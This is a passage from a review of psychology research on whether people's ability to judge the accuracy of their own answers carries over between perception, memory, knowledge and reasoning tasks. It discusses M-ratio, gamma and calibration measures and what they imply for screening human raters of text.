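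*Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* (Palmer, David and Fleming, 2014) shows how much a few people can affect a correlation in a small sample. In the memory task, taken from McCurdy, people studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds and then chose between an old and a new word. In the visual task, they saw two displays of six gratings and said which contained one that stood out. Among the 32 people aged 18 and over who did both tasks, M-ratios correlated at 0.40. Two people had memory scores more than two standard deviations from the average, and without them the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer significant. M-ratios on the memory task ranged from −2.25 to 1.85, which is far too wide to reflect only real differences in ability.

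A later experiment, *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, took its memory tasks from the brain-imaging study and again tested 24 people. The correlation between vision and memory was −0.17, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.17. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no correlation by about three to one, which the researchers call weak evidence. The interval only just excludes the 0.25 that Lee and colleagues found, so the result is some evidence against their finding, though not conclusive.

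### Nineteen experiments pooled

Rouault and colleagues ran a meta-analysis of 19 experiments from 12 papers that had measured people's M-ratio or AUROC2 on two or more tasks. Nine experiments compared perceptual tasks with one another, such as vision with hearing, and ten compared perception with memory. When an experiment covered several senses, the researchers averaged its correlations into one.

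Across all 19 experiments, the pooled correlation was 0.27 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.41). It was 0.55 (0.34 to 0.76) for pairs of perceptual tasks and 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21), not significantly different from zero, when a perceptual task was paired with a memory task. The intervals are symmetrical, so these figures are probably on the transformed scale that meta-analysts use for pooling. On the ordinary scale, the correlation between perceptual tasks would be about 0.50, and the other two would barely change.

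Taken at face value, this suggests that people's self-monitoring ability carries over from one perceptual task to another but not from perception to memory. Rouault and colleagues warn that the null result for memory may reflect low power, since some of the experiments in the memory group compared a yes/no task with a forced choice and many had small samples. If the real correlation between measured scores is 0.09, a single study would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

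Noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true one is higher. If the scores in these experiments had an average reliability of 0.40, a measured correlation of 0.09 would correspond to a latent correlation of about 0.23, and the top of the interval to about 0.53. The 0.28 that Mazancieux and colleagues estimated for dots and word pairs falls within that range. But the same correction would also raise the correlation between perceptual tasks, so noise does not explain why the two groups of correlations differ unless people's memory scores are much noisier than their perceptual ones. In Palmer's results, the M-ratio varied more than twice as much on the memory task as on the visual one, which suggests that noisier memory scores may be part of the explanation.

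The meta-analysis only mildly supports the idea that format explains the disagreement about memory. If format had a large effect, the ten results should have varied more than chance allows. An estimated 38% of the variation came from real differences between experiments, but this was not significant (p = 0.09). With only ten experiments, the test could easily have missed real differences, so it does not rule out an effect of format.

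### The feature people judge

The grouping into perception and memory may also be too coarse. *Correlated individual differences suggest a common mechanism underlying metacognition in visual perception* (Samaha and Postle, 2017) compared visual perception with visual short-term memory, which holds an image in mind for a few seconds. When both tasks involved judging the orientation of a grating, people whose confidence was more informative in perception also tended to have more informative confidence in memory. When the perception task used contrast instead and the memory task still used orientation, the correlation disappeared.

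People judged different features in the two comparisons, but the pair of domains was the same, so the domain cannot explain the change. One possible reason is that people learn, or simply have, a sense of how good their impressions of a certain feature are, and use it wherever that feature matters. Rouault and colleagues suggest a more modest explanation: remembering an orientation for a few seconds may rely on the same visual processes as seeing it, in which case the two orientation tasks are barely different domains.

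Song and colleagues' *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (2011) reported a result that seems to conflict with this. Its 18 participants judged contrast in one visual task and orientation in another, and the accuracy of their confidence on one predicted its accuracy on the other. How well they saw differences in contrast was unrelated to how well they saw differences in orientation, so general visual skill does not explain the link. Both findings could hold if metacognitive accuracy correlates between tasks that share a domain or a feature, but not between tasks that share neither. No one has tested that idea with enough people to know whether it is right.

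Within perception, the evidence that self-monitoring carries over between tasks is strongest for tasks that use different senses. Faivre, Filevich and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral, modeling, and electrophysiological evidence for supramodality in human metacognition*, found that M-ratios correlated across visual, auditory, tactile and audiovisual forced-choice tasks. In the audiovisual task, a model in which confidence draws on a single combined signal fitted people's ratings best. The preprint's title used "domain-generality", which the team replaced with "supramodality", meaning shared across the senses, a fairer description of what they tested.

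Other experiments found that metacognitive sensitivity does not always correlate across perceptual tasks. Rouault and colleagues describe an experiment by Ais and colleagues with four tasks: comparing sounds, comparing brightness, comparing contrast and naming a letter from a briefly flashed array. Sensitivity correlated only between the sound and brightness tasks, even though brightness and contrast are both visual. In an experiment by Garfinkel and colleagues, people's sensitivity in judging their own heartbeat correlated with their sensitivity in judging resistance to their breathing, but neither correlated with their sensitivity in a touch task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this result is awkward for their account, because two of the tasks correlated although none was a forced choice.

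The laboratory that found a correlation of −0.17 between vision and memory also tested people's confidence about their own movements. With 30 people, M-ratios for movement correlated with those for vision (0.46) and with those for a task combining movement and vision (0.57). Vision and the combined task correlated at only 0.27, which was not significant, although the same laboratory had found a correlation between them before. The combined task has a visual component, so its correlation with vision should be among the highest, and the failure to repeat the earlier result illustrates how unstable estimates from 30 people are.

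Rouault and colleagues suggest treating the difference between tasks as a matter of degree. They add that monitoring may be organised differently from the processes it monitors, so laboratory categories such as "perception" and "memory" need not match the divisions within metacognitive ability. In their account, monitoring draws on both what a person perceives and what they do in response, so two tasks with the same kind of response could share some monitoring even if one involves sight and the other sound. Whether a person compares two items or judges one, and which feature they judge, could then affect the correlation between tasks as much as the domain does.

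Less work has explored whether metacognitive ability is shared across types of memory. In a conference presentation, *Evidence for a Domain-General Metacognitive Ability for Visual Working Memory*, Altayar and Fukuda (2026) report a shared ability across short-term and long-term memory for images. If the finding holds up, it would suggest that metacognitive ability in short-term memory is linked to that in long-term memory, in addition to the link with perception that Samaha and Postle reported.

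### Three hundred adults aged 18 to 83

McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of vision and memory together, *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*. They preregistered their plan and recruited 304 adults online, about 50 in each of six age groups. They presented the tasks as a game to keep people engaged. In the memory task, people saw a set of images for two seconds and then chose the familiar one of two. In the visual task, they saw a mixture of red and blue shapes for three seconds and said which colour was more numerous. After each answer, they marked their confidence on a line from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain". Everyone did at least 100 trials of each task, and a staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to target 71% correct.

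Using the hierarchical model, McWilliams and colleagues estimated a latent correlation of 0.60 between efficiency in the two tasks, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.79. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 in their forced-choice experiment, but they correlated separately estimated M-ratios, and noise in those estimates lowers the correlation. If the M-ratios had a reliability of about 0.50, a latent correlation of 0.60 would produce a measured one of 0.30. Both studies therefore support a substantial shared component, provided that the reliability is about right.

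Pooling the experiments on perception and memory had given a much lower figure, and the difference is hard to attribute to any one cause. The task formats may have contributed to it. McWilliams and colleagues call both of their tasks forced choices, but in the visual one people classify a single display as mostly red or mostly blue. By Lee's strict definition that is closer to a yes/no judgment, although neither answer reports an absence. Lee's explanation would therefore predict this result, since the memory task was a true forced choice and people never had to judge how sure they were that something was missing.

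A staircase could also create a false correlation if some people's difficulty levels vary more than others' in both tasks, which would inflate those people's M-ratios on both. McWilliams and colleagues found that the variability of a person's difficulty level did not predict their efficiency on either task. They could not rule out a shared influence such as effort, because people did both tasks in one sitting. Lee's participants also did both tasks in one sitting, but their scores showed little correlation when a yes/no task was involved. If effort were the whole explanation, it should have linked their scores too.

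The correlation did not change detectably with age. Estimates for the six groups ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and only the interval for people aged 48 to 57 included zero. But with 50 people in each group, the intervals were so wide (0.23 to 1.00 for the youngest group) that the study would have missed a moderate change.

Average efficiency, by contrast, varied widely between tasks. In this study the M-ratio was 1.07 for memory and 0.55 for vision. In Palmer's study the order was reversed, with 0.73 for memory and 1.08 for vision. Evidently people are not better at monitoring one domain in general, and which domain scores higher depends on the details of the task. A screener who set a fixed pass mark, such as an M-ratio of 0.8, would pass most candidates on one of these tasks and fail most on another, so a candidate's score is meaningful only when compared with other people's scores on the same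 items.

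## Evidence from knowledge and reasoning tasks

In the perception and memory experiments, people judged something in front of them or something they had seen a few minutes earlier. Checking a written claim depends more on prior knowledge and reasoning. Far fewer researchers have compared self-monitoring across tasks that rely on knowledge and reasoning, and those who have don't all score it the same way. Laboratory psychologists mostly use the M-ratio, while educational psychologists, who study tests and exams, mostly use older indices. Some of the disagreement between their results comes from this difference in scoring.

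### Vision, memory and two kinds of trivia

Lund and colleagues preregistered a study meant to avoid two faults of earlier work: poor control over task performance, and too few participants to detect a modest correlation. They measured metacognition in visual perception, episodic memory (memory for things met on a particular occasion, such as a studied list) and semantic memory (knowledge of facts). For semantic memory, they developed a trivia task on nutrition and global economics that adapts its difficulty to the person answering, as the staircases in the vision and episodic memory experiments did.

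An experimenter can easily adapt the difficulty of a dot task by adding or removing a few dots, but adapting the difficulty of factual questions is harder. In the Grenoble study, Mazancieux and colleagues gave everyone the same forty general-knowledge questions, so the people who knew the most made the fewest errors, and an M-ratio depends heavily on errors.

Lund and colleagues found that both confidence level and efficiency correlated across domains, even after they controlled for cognitive ability. This control rules out the explanation that the correlations arose because people with higher cognitive ability do better on every measure. Up to 15% to 20% of the variation was shared, so the highest correlations were about 0.39 to 0.45 (the square root of the shared variance). This is near the middle of the range of latent correlations from Grenoble.

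Even if the latent correlation were 0.45, a qualification score with a reliability of 0.30, which is plausible for forty items, would account for only about 6% of the variance in candidates' true efficiency on the target task.

The lowest correlation was between nutrition and economics. Lund and colleagues had not expected this, since they had matched the two trivia tasks on performance and surface features. If metacognitive ability carried over more easily between similar tasks, this pair should have had the highest correlation. It is also the pair closest to screening. An organiser who tests candidates on one subject and then gives them questions in the same layout on another has made the tasks about as similar as she can without repeating the subject.

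Lund and colleagues suggest that *metacognitive priors*, the beliefs people hold about their own ability before seeing any particular question, may be responsible. Suppose Ana, the imaginary rater from the start, cooks often and thinks she knows a lot about food, but has never followed economics. Her confidence in an answer would depend on both her impression of the question and how much she thinks she knows about the subject. People probably differ more in how good they think they are at school-like subjects than in how good they think they are at comparing patterns on a screen.

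Under this explanation, beliefs can weaken the correlation between efficiencies only if they vary by topic within a domain. If Ana's belief raises her confidence equally on every nutrition question, it doesn't change how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But she might correctly think that she knows vegetables well and fats badly, and wrongly think that she knows European economies better than Asian ones. Her confidence would then be informative about food and misleading about economics. Lund and colleagues suggest priors as a direction for further research, and the explanation remains untested.

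*Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025) tested 330 people on memory, vision, nutrition and socioeconomic facts. Confidence was shared across the domains, but people updated their beliefs about their own abilities separately in each one. For example, learning that they knew less about nutrition than they had thought did not change their beliefs about their knowledge of economics. This fits the idea that people hold separate self-beliefs for separate subjects and makes it more plausible that such beliefs lower the correlation in efficiency, though it does not show that they do.

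Noise could also make the correlation between the two trivia tasks the lowest. Suppose the true correlation is 0.45 for every pair of tasks, but reliability is 0.30 for the trivia scores and 0.60 for the vision and memory scores. By the attenuation formula, the observed correlation would be 0.27 between vision and memory, 0.19 between vision and either trivia task, and 0.14 between the two trivia tasks, where both scores are noisy. People's knowledge is uneven, so trivia scores could well be noisier. Hierarchical estimation should remove most of this effect if its assumptions hold. Asking each person more questions would help distinguish the two explanations, because the gap should shrink if noise causes it and persist if people's beliefs do.

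### Countries and dots

Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, also compared knowledge with perception. They mainly wanted to know whether psychiatric symptoms are associated with distorted confidence in more than one domain. The 473 participants did both tasks online. In each of 136 dot trials, they saw two boxes for 0.4 seconds and chose the one with more dots. One box always held 272 dots, and the other held up to 64 more or fewer. In each of 144 knowledge trials, they saw two country names and had ten seconds to choose the country with the larger population. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each answer.

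People's results on the two tasks correlated significantly, but the correlation could still be small. With 473 people, any correlation above about 0.09 passes the usual significance threshold, and a correlation of 0.09 would be almost useless for screening.

The dot and population tasks are also similar because in both, people compare two quantities, and the difficulty depends on how far apart the quantities are. The country pairs ranged from nearly equal populations to one about sixty times the other. People could base their confidence in both tasks on how large the difference feels, much as Mazancieux and colleagues suggested for dots and general knowledge in their own data. Many judgments about text, such as whether a paragraph misreports its source, involve no such difference, so a correlation between the dot and population tasks is weak evidence about the metacognitive ability of a rater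 who makes them.

### Calibration and resolution

Educational psychologists usually distinguish calibration from resolution. *Calibration* is how closely a person's average confidence matches the share of answers she gets right. *Resolution* is their term for metacognitive sensitivity.

Dentakos (2019), in *Do You Know What You Don't Know?*, measured both on three tests: general knowledge, financial calculation and probability calculation. The last two are closer to practical reasoning than most tasks in this literature. Each question had four options, and people rated their confidence in their choice from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. The calibration index was

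resistance to overconfidence = 1 − |average confidence − share correct|

Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 60% right scores 0.80. Despite the index's name, underconfidence also lowers the score, because the index uses only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

For resolution, Dentakos used the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. To compute it, one pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and ignores pairs with equal confidence. If C is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and D the number in which the wrong answer does, then

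gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma is 1 if confidence is always higher for right answers, and 0 if it is unrelated to whether answers are right.

Calibration correlated significantly across the three tests, but resolution did not. Dentakos concluded that calibration is a general trait, while resolution is specific to the domain. General intellectual ability and working memory predicted both indices. Neither index predicted academic averages.

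The result is discouraging for an organiser who wants to know which of a rater's answers to trust, because that requires resolution. The correlation in calibration helps little, because a stable habit of giving high or low ratings is enough to produce it. If two people each get 75% right on general knowledge and 55% right on probability, and one rates every answer 75% while the other rates every answer 95%, the first scores 1.00 and 0.80 for calibration and the second scores 0.80 and 0.60. The first person is better calibrated on both tests, yet neither gives higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones.

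Calibration also rises with task performance in people who are overconfident, as most people are. If someone's confidence stays at 80%, improving from 55% to 75% correct raises their calibration score from 0.75 to 0.95 with no change in self-monitoring. Part of the correlation in calibration between tests may therefore arise because some people perform better on all three tests.

### School and college tests

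The same difficulty affects older studies that support a general ability. Schraw, Dunkle, Bendixen and Roedel (1995) compared students' monitoring on tests in five subjects. Dentakos reports that the accuracy of the students' judgments correlated across subjects, and that the researchers concluded that general processes govern calibration whatever a person knows about the content. *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence* (West and Stanovich, 1997) examines overconfidence, which compares average confidence with average performance. Both studies concern how realistic people are about a test as a whole, and a person can be realistic about her total score without knowing which answers are wrong.

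Young children may lack even this general tendency. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that monitoring in arithmetic correlated with monitoring in spelling at 0.42 among children aged eight to nine, but that the two were unrelated in younger children.

Chen and colleagues analysed a much larger sample of 3,946 Chinese sixth-graders, who took verbal and mathematics assessments and then estimated their own performance. The researchers fitted one model to all the children at once instead of calculating the usual separate gamma for each child. They argue that separate gammas treat every score as free of error, even when it is based on few items, and that gamma mixes sensitivity with a general tendency to be confident. Their model gives each child an intercept, which is the child's estimate of their performance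 at their own average level, and a slope, which is how much the child's estimates rise and fall with their actual results.

The children's beliefs and motivation, such as their faith in their own academic ability, were associated mainly with the intercept and much less with the slope. That makes sense if confidence level is more a trait of the person than resolution is. It could also be because each child made only four assessments, which would show whether she is generally confident much better than whether her confidence follows her performance. The slope also concerns whole sections of a test, so a child who knows that her mathematics went worse than her reading may still be unable to identify a wrong answer in either.

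Kelemen, Frost and Weaver (2000), in *Individual Differences in Metacognition*, reached the opposite conclusion from Schraw and colleagues. People made four kinds of prediction common in research on learning. They judged how easy some material would be to learn, how likely they were to remember it, whether they would recognise an answer they could not recall, and how well they had understood a text. They returned a week later for a second session. People who remembered more, or were more confident, in one session or on one task tended to be so in the others, but the accuracy of their predictions was not stable across sessions or tasks.

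The paper's subtitle is "Evidence against a general metacognitive ability", but its scores had such low test–retest reliability that they could not correlate much across tasks, even if people had a strong general ability. The predictions also differ from confidence in an answer already given. In their review of perception and memory, Mazancieux and colleagues note that judgments of how easy something will be to learn are usually poor or moderate guides to how well people learn it. People make such predictions before attempting anything, so they have little evidence to go on.

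Glenberg and Epstein (1987) found that adults who knew a lot about music or physics were no better at monitoring themselves in their own field. This finding does not support using a candidate's subject expertise in place of a test of self-monitoring.

### How lucky guesses distort the scores

Earlier researchers treated gamma as independent of task performance, and they valued it mainly because this would let them compare good and poor students fairly. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) shows that gamma is not independent of performance when people can guess. Someone who is guessing should have low confidence, but a correct guess made with low confidence lowers her gamma. People who know less guess more, so their scores are lowered more.

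The table gives a worked example with two hypothetical students. The strong student knows 80 of 100 answers, the weak student knows 20, and both guess the rest. They monitor themselves equally well, in that each is sure of 90% of the answers they know and 10% of the answers they guess.

| Question format | Student | Right | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
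| Written answer | Strong | 80% | 90% | 10% | 0.98 |
| Written answer | Weak | 20% | 90% | 10% | 0.98 |
| Four options | Strong | 85% | 85% | 10% | 0.96 |
| Four options | Weak | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Two options | Strong | 90% | 81% | 10% | 0.95 |
| Two options | Weak | 60% | 37% | 10% | 0.68 |

When students write their answers, guesses almost never succeed, so the students get the same gamma. When they choose between two options, half of the guesses succeed, and the weak student looks much worse at monitoring, although she is not. A rater who chooses the better of two texts is also answering a question with two options.

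Vuorre and Metcalfe first looked for the effect in six experiments in which pupils and university students took four-option mathematics tests. In one, 92 students aged 13 or 14 at a New York public school each answered 40 algebra or functions problems over four days and rated their confidence from 0 ("I completely guessed") to 5. Students who got more problems right also had better resolution, but the guessing problem alone could produce this correlation. When Vuorre and Metcalfe simulated students whose confidence was subject to that problem, the usual measures of resolution became more biased downwards as performance fell. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that students who know what they don't know learn more.

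They then ran an experiment comparing multiple-choice questions with free responses. Resolution correlated with performance on the multiple-choice questions but not on the free responses, as the guessing account predicts. This is one experiment, but it helps explain earlier work on reading, where a study with short-answer tests had found no correlation between comprehension and resolution and another with true/false questions had found a positive one.

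Dentakos used questions with four options, so the effect of guessing alone would tend to give people who did well on all three tests higher gammas on all three. That should have helped her find a general ability, but she found no correlation, so her null result is a little stronger than it first appears. However, gamma from a test of moderate length is a noisy score, like the M-ratio, and noise could have hidden a real correlation.

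The M-ratio has the same problem when people either know an answer or guess it. When the same two students answer questions with two options, the strong student has a d′ of 2.56 and a meta-d′ of about 3.34, which gives an M-ratio of 1.30. The weak student has a d′ of 0.51 and a meta-d′ of about 1.37, which gives an M-ratio of 2.7. The two are equally good at monitoring themselves, but gamma made the weak student look worse than the strong one, and the M-ratio makes her look about twice as good.

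This happens because signal detection theory assumes that the strength of evidence varies continuously. An ideal rater with a d′ of 0.51 has weak evidence on every question and is never very sure of an answer. The weak student has excellent evidence on 20 questions and none on the rest, and she can tell the two groups apart. Mazancieux and her co-authors had the same doubt about word lists, because people remember some words outright. Real knowledge is rarely all or nothing, so the distortion is probably smaller in real data than in this example. Rahnev's advice to keep d′ above 1 would also exclude the weak student. Still, Benwell and colleagues found higher average efficiency for country populations than for dots, and part of that difference could come from pairs of countries for which people simply knew the answer.

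Both distortions depend on differences in how much people know, so the best protection is to choose questions for each person so that everyone does about equally well. Lund's adaptive trivia task aims to do this, which is a good reason to trust its correlations over those from fixed tests. A screener with a large bank of items with known answers could do the same. She could also ask for written answers to some questions, though they would need to be marked.

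### Reasoning

There is even less evidence on reasoning. Mazancieux and colleagues restrict their 2023 review to memory and perception because researchers have done "very little work" linking other domains. Several of the existing studies involve some calculation, but calculation with one right answer is only a small part of reasoning.

The letters-and-numbers task comes closest to reasoning among the Grenoble tasks, but a typical participant made only about four errors on it. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a pilot study that reanalysed the Grenoble data, reports substantial ceiling effects, accuracy inflated by the two-option format, and missing confidence ratings. Its redesigned set of tasks replaces the general-knowledge questions with a sustained-attention task, so the larger study it prepares for will not add evidence on knowledge.

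Dentakos's financial and probability questions come closest to testing reasoning on practical problems, and people's resolution on one of these tests did not predict their resolution on another. The mathematics experiments that Vuorre and Metcalfe analysed examine confidence only within mathematics. *Contested science* also covers a single domain, measuring how well people's confidence tracked their interpretations of scientific evidence.

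Valk and colleagues (2016) compared distant domains and found no link between people's metacognition in a perceptual discrimination task and their metacognition in higher-order cognition. This result would be expected if monitoring one's reasoning is a separate skill. It is also common when a modest correlation exists, because noisy scores shrink the observed correlation and all but the largest studies then tend to miss it.

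The 2026 analysis of ten tasks, *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, suggests a middle position, in which people have one metacognitive module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. If that is right, a qualification task made of dots or pictures would be a poor way to screen people who will judge text, and written questions would be better. But Lund found only a weak link between metacognitive ability in nutrition and in economics, so even written questions may not carry over well to a different subject.

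People also monitor themselves better on some kinds of mental work than on others. Dentakos notes that resolution is typically high in problem solving and low in reading comprehension. People solving a problem can often tell when their method has failed or their answer is absurd, but a reader who has misunderstood a passage may still think it makes sense. Vuorre and Metcalfe also identify comprehension as a task in which confidence and accuracy are sometimes only weakly related.

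That difference matters to a screener because rating text is largely reading, while the easiest qualification task to write and mark is a set of short problems with definite answers. When everyone's resolution is low, people differ less in it, so a qualification score has less to predict. A candidate who keeps her rank when she moves from solving problems to reading may also give much less informative confidence ratings than she gave on the test.

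*Investigating Metacognition across Domains*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, compares three domains and draws on the literature on reasoning about science. It also proposes a method for measuring metacognitive sensitivity in real-world data, based on online assessments in a college course. If the method works, researchers could use ordinary coursework, in which students answer many questions in several subjects over months, to collect numbers of items per person that laboratory sessions rarely reach. The university has embargoed the dissertation until 5 December 2026.

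## The level of confidence and the cues behind it

People's average confidence carries over from one task to another better than the accuracy of their confidence does. Benwell and colleagues compared a task about dots with one about country populations, and confidence was the measure that correlated most strongly between the two. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, found a similar pattern between two visual tasks. They had 138 people judge which of two grids had more filled squares and, in a separate task, which had the stronger contrast. Each task had 150 trials, and a staircase held accuracy near 70%. Average confidence correlated at 0.82 between the tasks, and the M-ratio at 0.27.

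Noise accounts for some of the gap, because every rating helps to estimate a person's average confidence, whereas the M-ratio depends heavily on the few trials she gets wrong. Average confidence also describes only a person's ratings, while the M-ratio describes how those ratings relate to right and wrong answers, which depends on the task as well as the person.

### Three experiments with 200 trials per task

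Hu, Yang and Luo (2022), in *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, compared confidence level with efficiency in three online experiments. Each had 68 participants, who did two forced-choice tasks of 200 trials and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every answer.

The experiments used three tasks in different pairings. In the colour task, people saw two rectangles, each partly blue and partly orange, and chose the one with more blue. In the dot task, they chose the circle with more dots. In the memory task, they studied 200 words and then picked the studied word from each of 200 pairs. The first experiment split the words into four lists of 50, with a test after each. The second showed all 200 words one at a time, for 1.5 seconds each, before a single long test, and people did much worse than in the first.

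The table gives the correlation between the two tasks for each measure. The weight on experience, in the last column, comes from a model explained below.

| Experiment | Tasks | d′ | Average confidence | M-ratio | Weight on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colours and words | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Dots and words | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Colours and dots | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

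Average confidence correlated more strongly across domains than the M-ratio did in every experiment. Its weakest correlation, 0.29, came from the experiment with the hard memory test. Confidence partly follows performance, and people's performance on the words was unrelated to their performance on the dots, so a test that many people found very hard may have weakened the correlation.

The correlation of 0.11 for the M-ratio in that experiment is probably too low. A few people were almost guessing on the words, with a d′ below 0.1, and their M-ratios were extreme. Kendall's rank correlation, which limits the influence of such values, was 0.17 and just significant. For normally distributed data, this corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.26, close to the 0.27 in the first experiment.

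In the third experiment, people's M-ratios on the two tasks correlated at only 0.14, which is surprising because both tasks were visual forced choices and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other. With 68 people, the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.37, which excludes the correlation of roughly 0.50 between perceptual tasks in the meta-analysis by Rouault and colleagues.

Noise could still explain the lower correlation for efficiency. If efficiency were as general as confidence level, with a true correlation of 0.73, the M-ratio would need a reliability of about 0.5 or less for the observed correlation to fall inside that interval. Guggenmos found reliabilities of at most 0.6 for tests of this length in the Confidence Database, so a value that low is possible. Hierarchical estimation might have settled the question with more people. With 68, it gave latent correlations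 of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.02 for the three experiments, and the interval for the last ran from −0.47 to 0.52.

### Confidence as a mixture of experience and belief

Hu and colleagues argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for identifying a general ability, because it reflects both how people form confidence and the demands of each task. They therefore fitted a model of how people form confidence, which Hu and others had originally developed for memory.

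In the model, each item gives a person some experience, such as how familiar a word feels, and that experience is only loosely related to how strong the memory really is. She also has a prior belief about how good she is at the task. She combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and her confidence follows from the result. The key quantity is σ, which expresses how loosely she thinks her experience tracks the truth. If her prior belief has a variance of 1, then

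weight on experience = 1 / (1 + σ²)

and the rest of the weight, σ² / (1 + σ²), goes to her prior belief.

Two imaginary raters, Dora and Emil, both believe that their typical memory strength is 1. Dora trusts her experience (σ = 0.5), so she gives it a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.80. Emil trusts his less (σ = 2) and gives it a weight of 1/5, or 0.20. Both see one item that feels very strong (an experience of 3) and one that feels weak (−1).

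| Rater | Weight on experience | Estimate for the strong item | Estimate for the weak item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.80 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 |
| Emil | 0.20 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 |

Dora's two estimates are 3.2 apart and Emil's only 0.8, so her ratings will range widely and his will cluster around his general opinion of himself. The fitting program infers the weight largely from this spread. But in any pair of items, both raters are surer of the stronger one. The weight therefore does not change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, provided the rating scale is fine enough to register Emil's small differences. How well confidence does this depends on how closely a person's experience tracks the truth, which the model treats separately.

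The weight correlated between tasks in all three experiments. In the first, its correlation of 0.37 was not significantly higher than the M-ratio's 0.27, but in the other two it was. Hu and colleagues then pooled six earlier experiments from the Confidence Database in which the same people had done perceptual and memory tasks. The pooled correlation was 0.45 for the weight (95% interval 0.36 to 0.54) and 0.13 for the M-ratio (0.01 to 0.25). Adding their own first two experiments barely changed either correlation.

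More than half of the people in those six experiments were Grenoble students tested by Mazancieux and colleagues. Each student did only 40 trials per task, so noise must have lowered the pooled figure for the M-ratio. The large difference between 0.45 and 0.13 therefore overstates how much more general the weight is than the M-ratio.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the process of forming confidence is largely shared between domains, even though the accuracy of that confidence is not. A more mundane explanation is that people have habits with rating scales. Some keep to 3 and 4 while others prefer the ends, and in the model a habit of staying near the middle would appear as heavy reliance on prior belief. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from the ratings alone. Under either, a candidate's weight on one task predicts how widely she will spread her ratings on another, but it does not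 help us find her errors.

### Why the same habit works in one task and fails in another

Nobody can look directly at whether an answer is right. According to the cue-utilization theory of the psychologist Asher Koriat (1997), on which Hu and colleagues draw, people infer it from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind. Applied to two tasks, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person gives each cue a certain weight when she decides how confident to be.
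2. In any particular task, each cue predicts errors well, badly or not at all.
3. Her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to the extent that the cues she relies on predict errors in that task.
4. She may rely on the same cues everywhere, but their power to predict errors can change from task to task, and her metacognitive sensitivity then changes with it.

Suppose Dora's main cue is ease of reading. On each item she reads two short passages, tries to choose the factually correct one, and marks herself "sure" whenever the passages were easy to read. She does 400 items about cooking and 400 about insurance. Half the items in each domain are easy to read, and she answers 75% of the items correctly in each.

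| Domain | Right when easy to read | Right when hard to read | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 170 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 57% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Insurance | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In cooking, the passages Dora finds easy are mostly about things she knows, so ease of reading is a good sign that she has chosen correctly. An editor has polished only some of the insurance passages, so their ease reflects the editing, not her knowledge. She bases her confidence on ease in both domains, has the same d′ in both, and is sure of exactly half her answers in each. A screener who tested her on cooking would think her about as self-aware as Ana, but her confidence about insurance doesn't indicate whether she is right. It would be misleading if she got the polished passages wrong more often. With the two figures for cooking swapped,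 she would be sure of 43% of her right answers and 70% of her wrong ones.

Emil might rely instead on whether he can remember where he learned a fact. If that cue predicts errors better in insurance than in cooking, he will be better than Dora at judging which of his answers are right in insurance, and worse in cooking. Across many people, such reversals can reduce the correlation between domains to zero, even though each person judges themselves the same way in both.

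People are usually more confident in answers they give quickly, and the strength of this tendency varies between people. Hu and colleagues measured reliance on this cue directly by calculating how steeply each person's confidence fell as response time rose in each task. Across eight experiments, the steepness in perceptual tasks correlated with the steepness in memory tasks at 0.36 (0.17 to 0.52), although the correlation varied between experiments by more than chance would produce. People with a steeper slope also tended to put more weight on experience. These results support the idea that people's reliance on a cue is consistent across tasks.

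The other half of the argument has less support. Hu and colleagues did not report how well response time predicted errors in each task, or measure which cues people used for colours and for dots. They attribute the low correlation in their third experiment (0.14) to a difference in cues, but it does not differ significantly from the correlations in the other experiments (0.27 and 0.11), so there may be little to explain. Their explanation could also fit almost any result, since two tasks always differ in some respect. A proper test would measure, in each task, how strongly each cue drives a person's confidence and how well it predicts their errors, and then check whether the match between these two measures predicts whose efficiency carries over from one task to the other.

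Existing results fit the account. Samaha and Postle found that efficiency carried over when both tasks concerned orientation, but not when one of them switched to contrast. Another result comes from *Measuring Metacognition of Direct and Indirect Parameters of Voluntary Movement* (Arbuzova, Peters and colleagues, 2021), in which people threw a ball and judged either the position of their arm or the path the ball took. The researchers also varied whether people had information from the movement itself, from vision, or from both.

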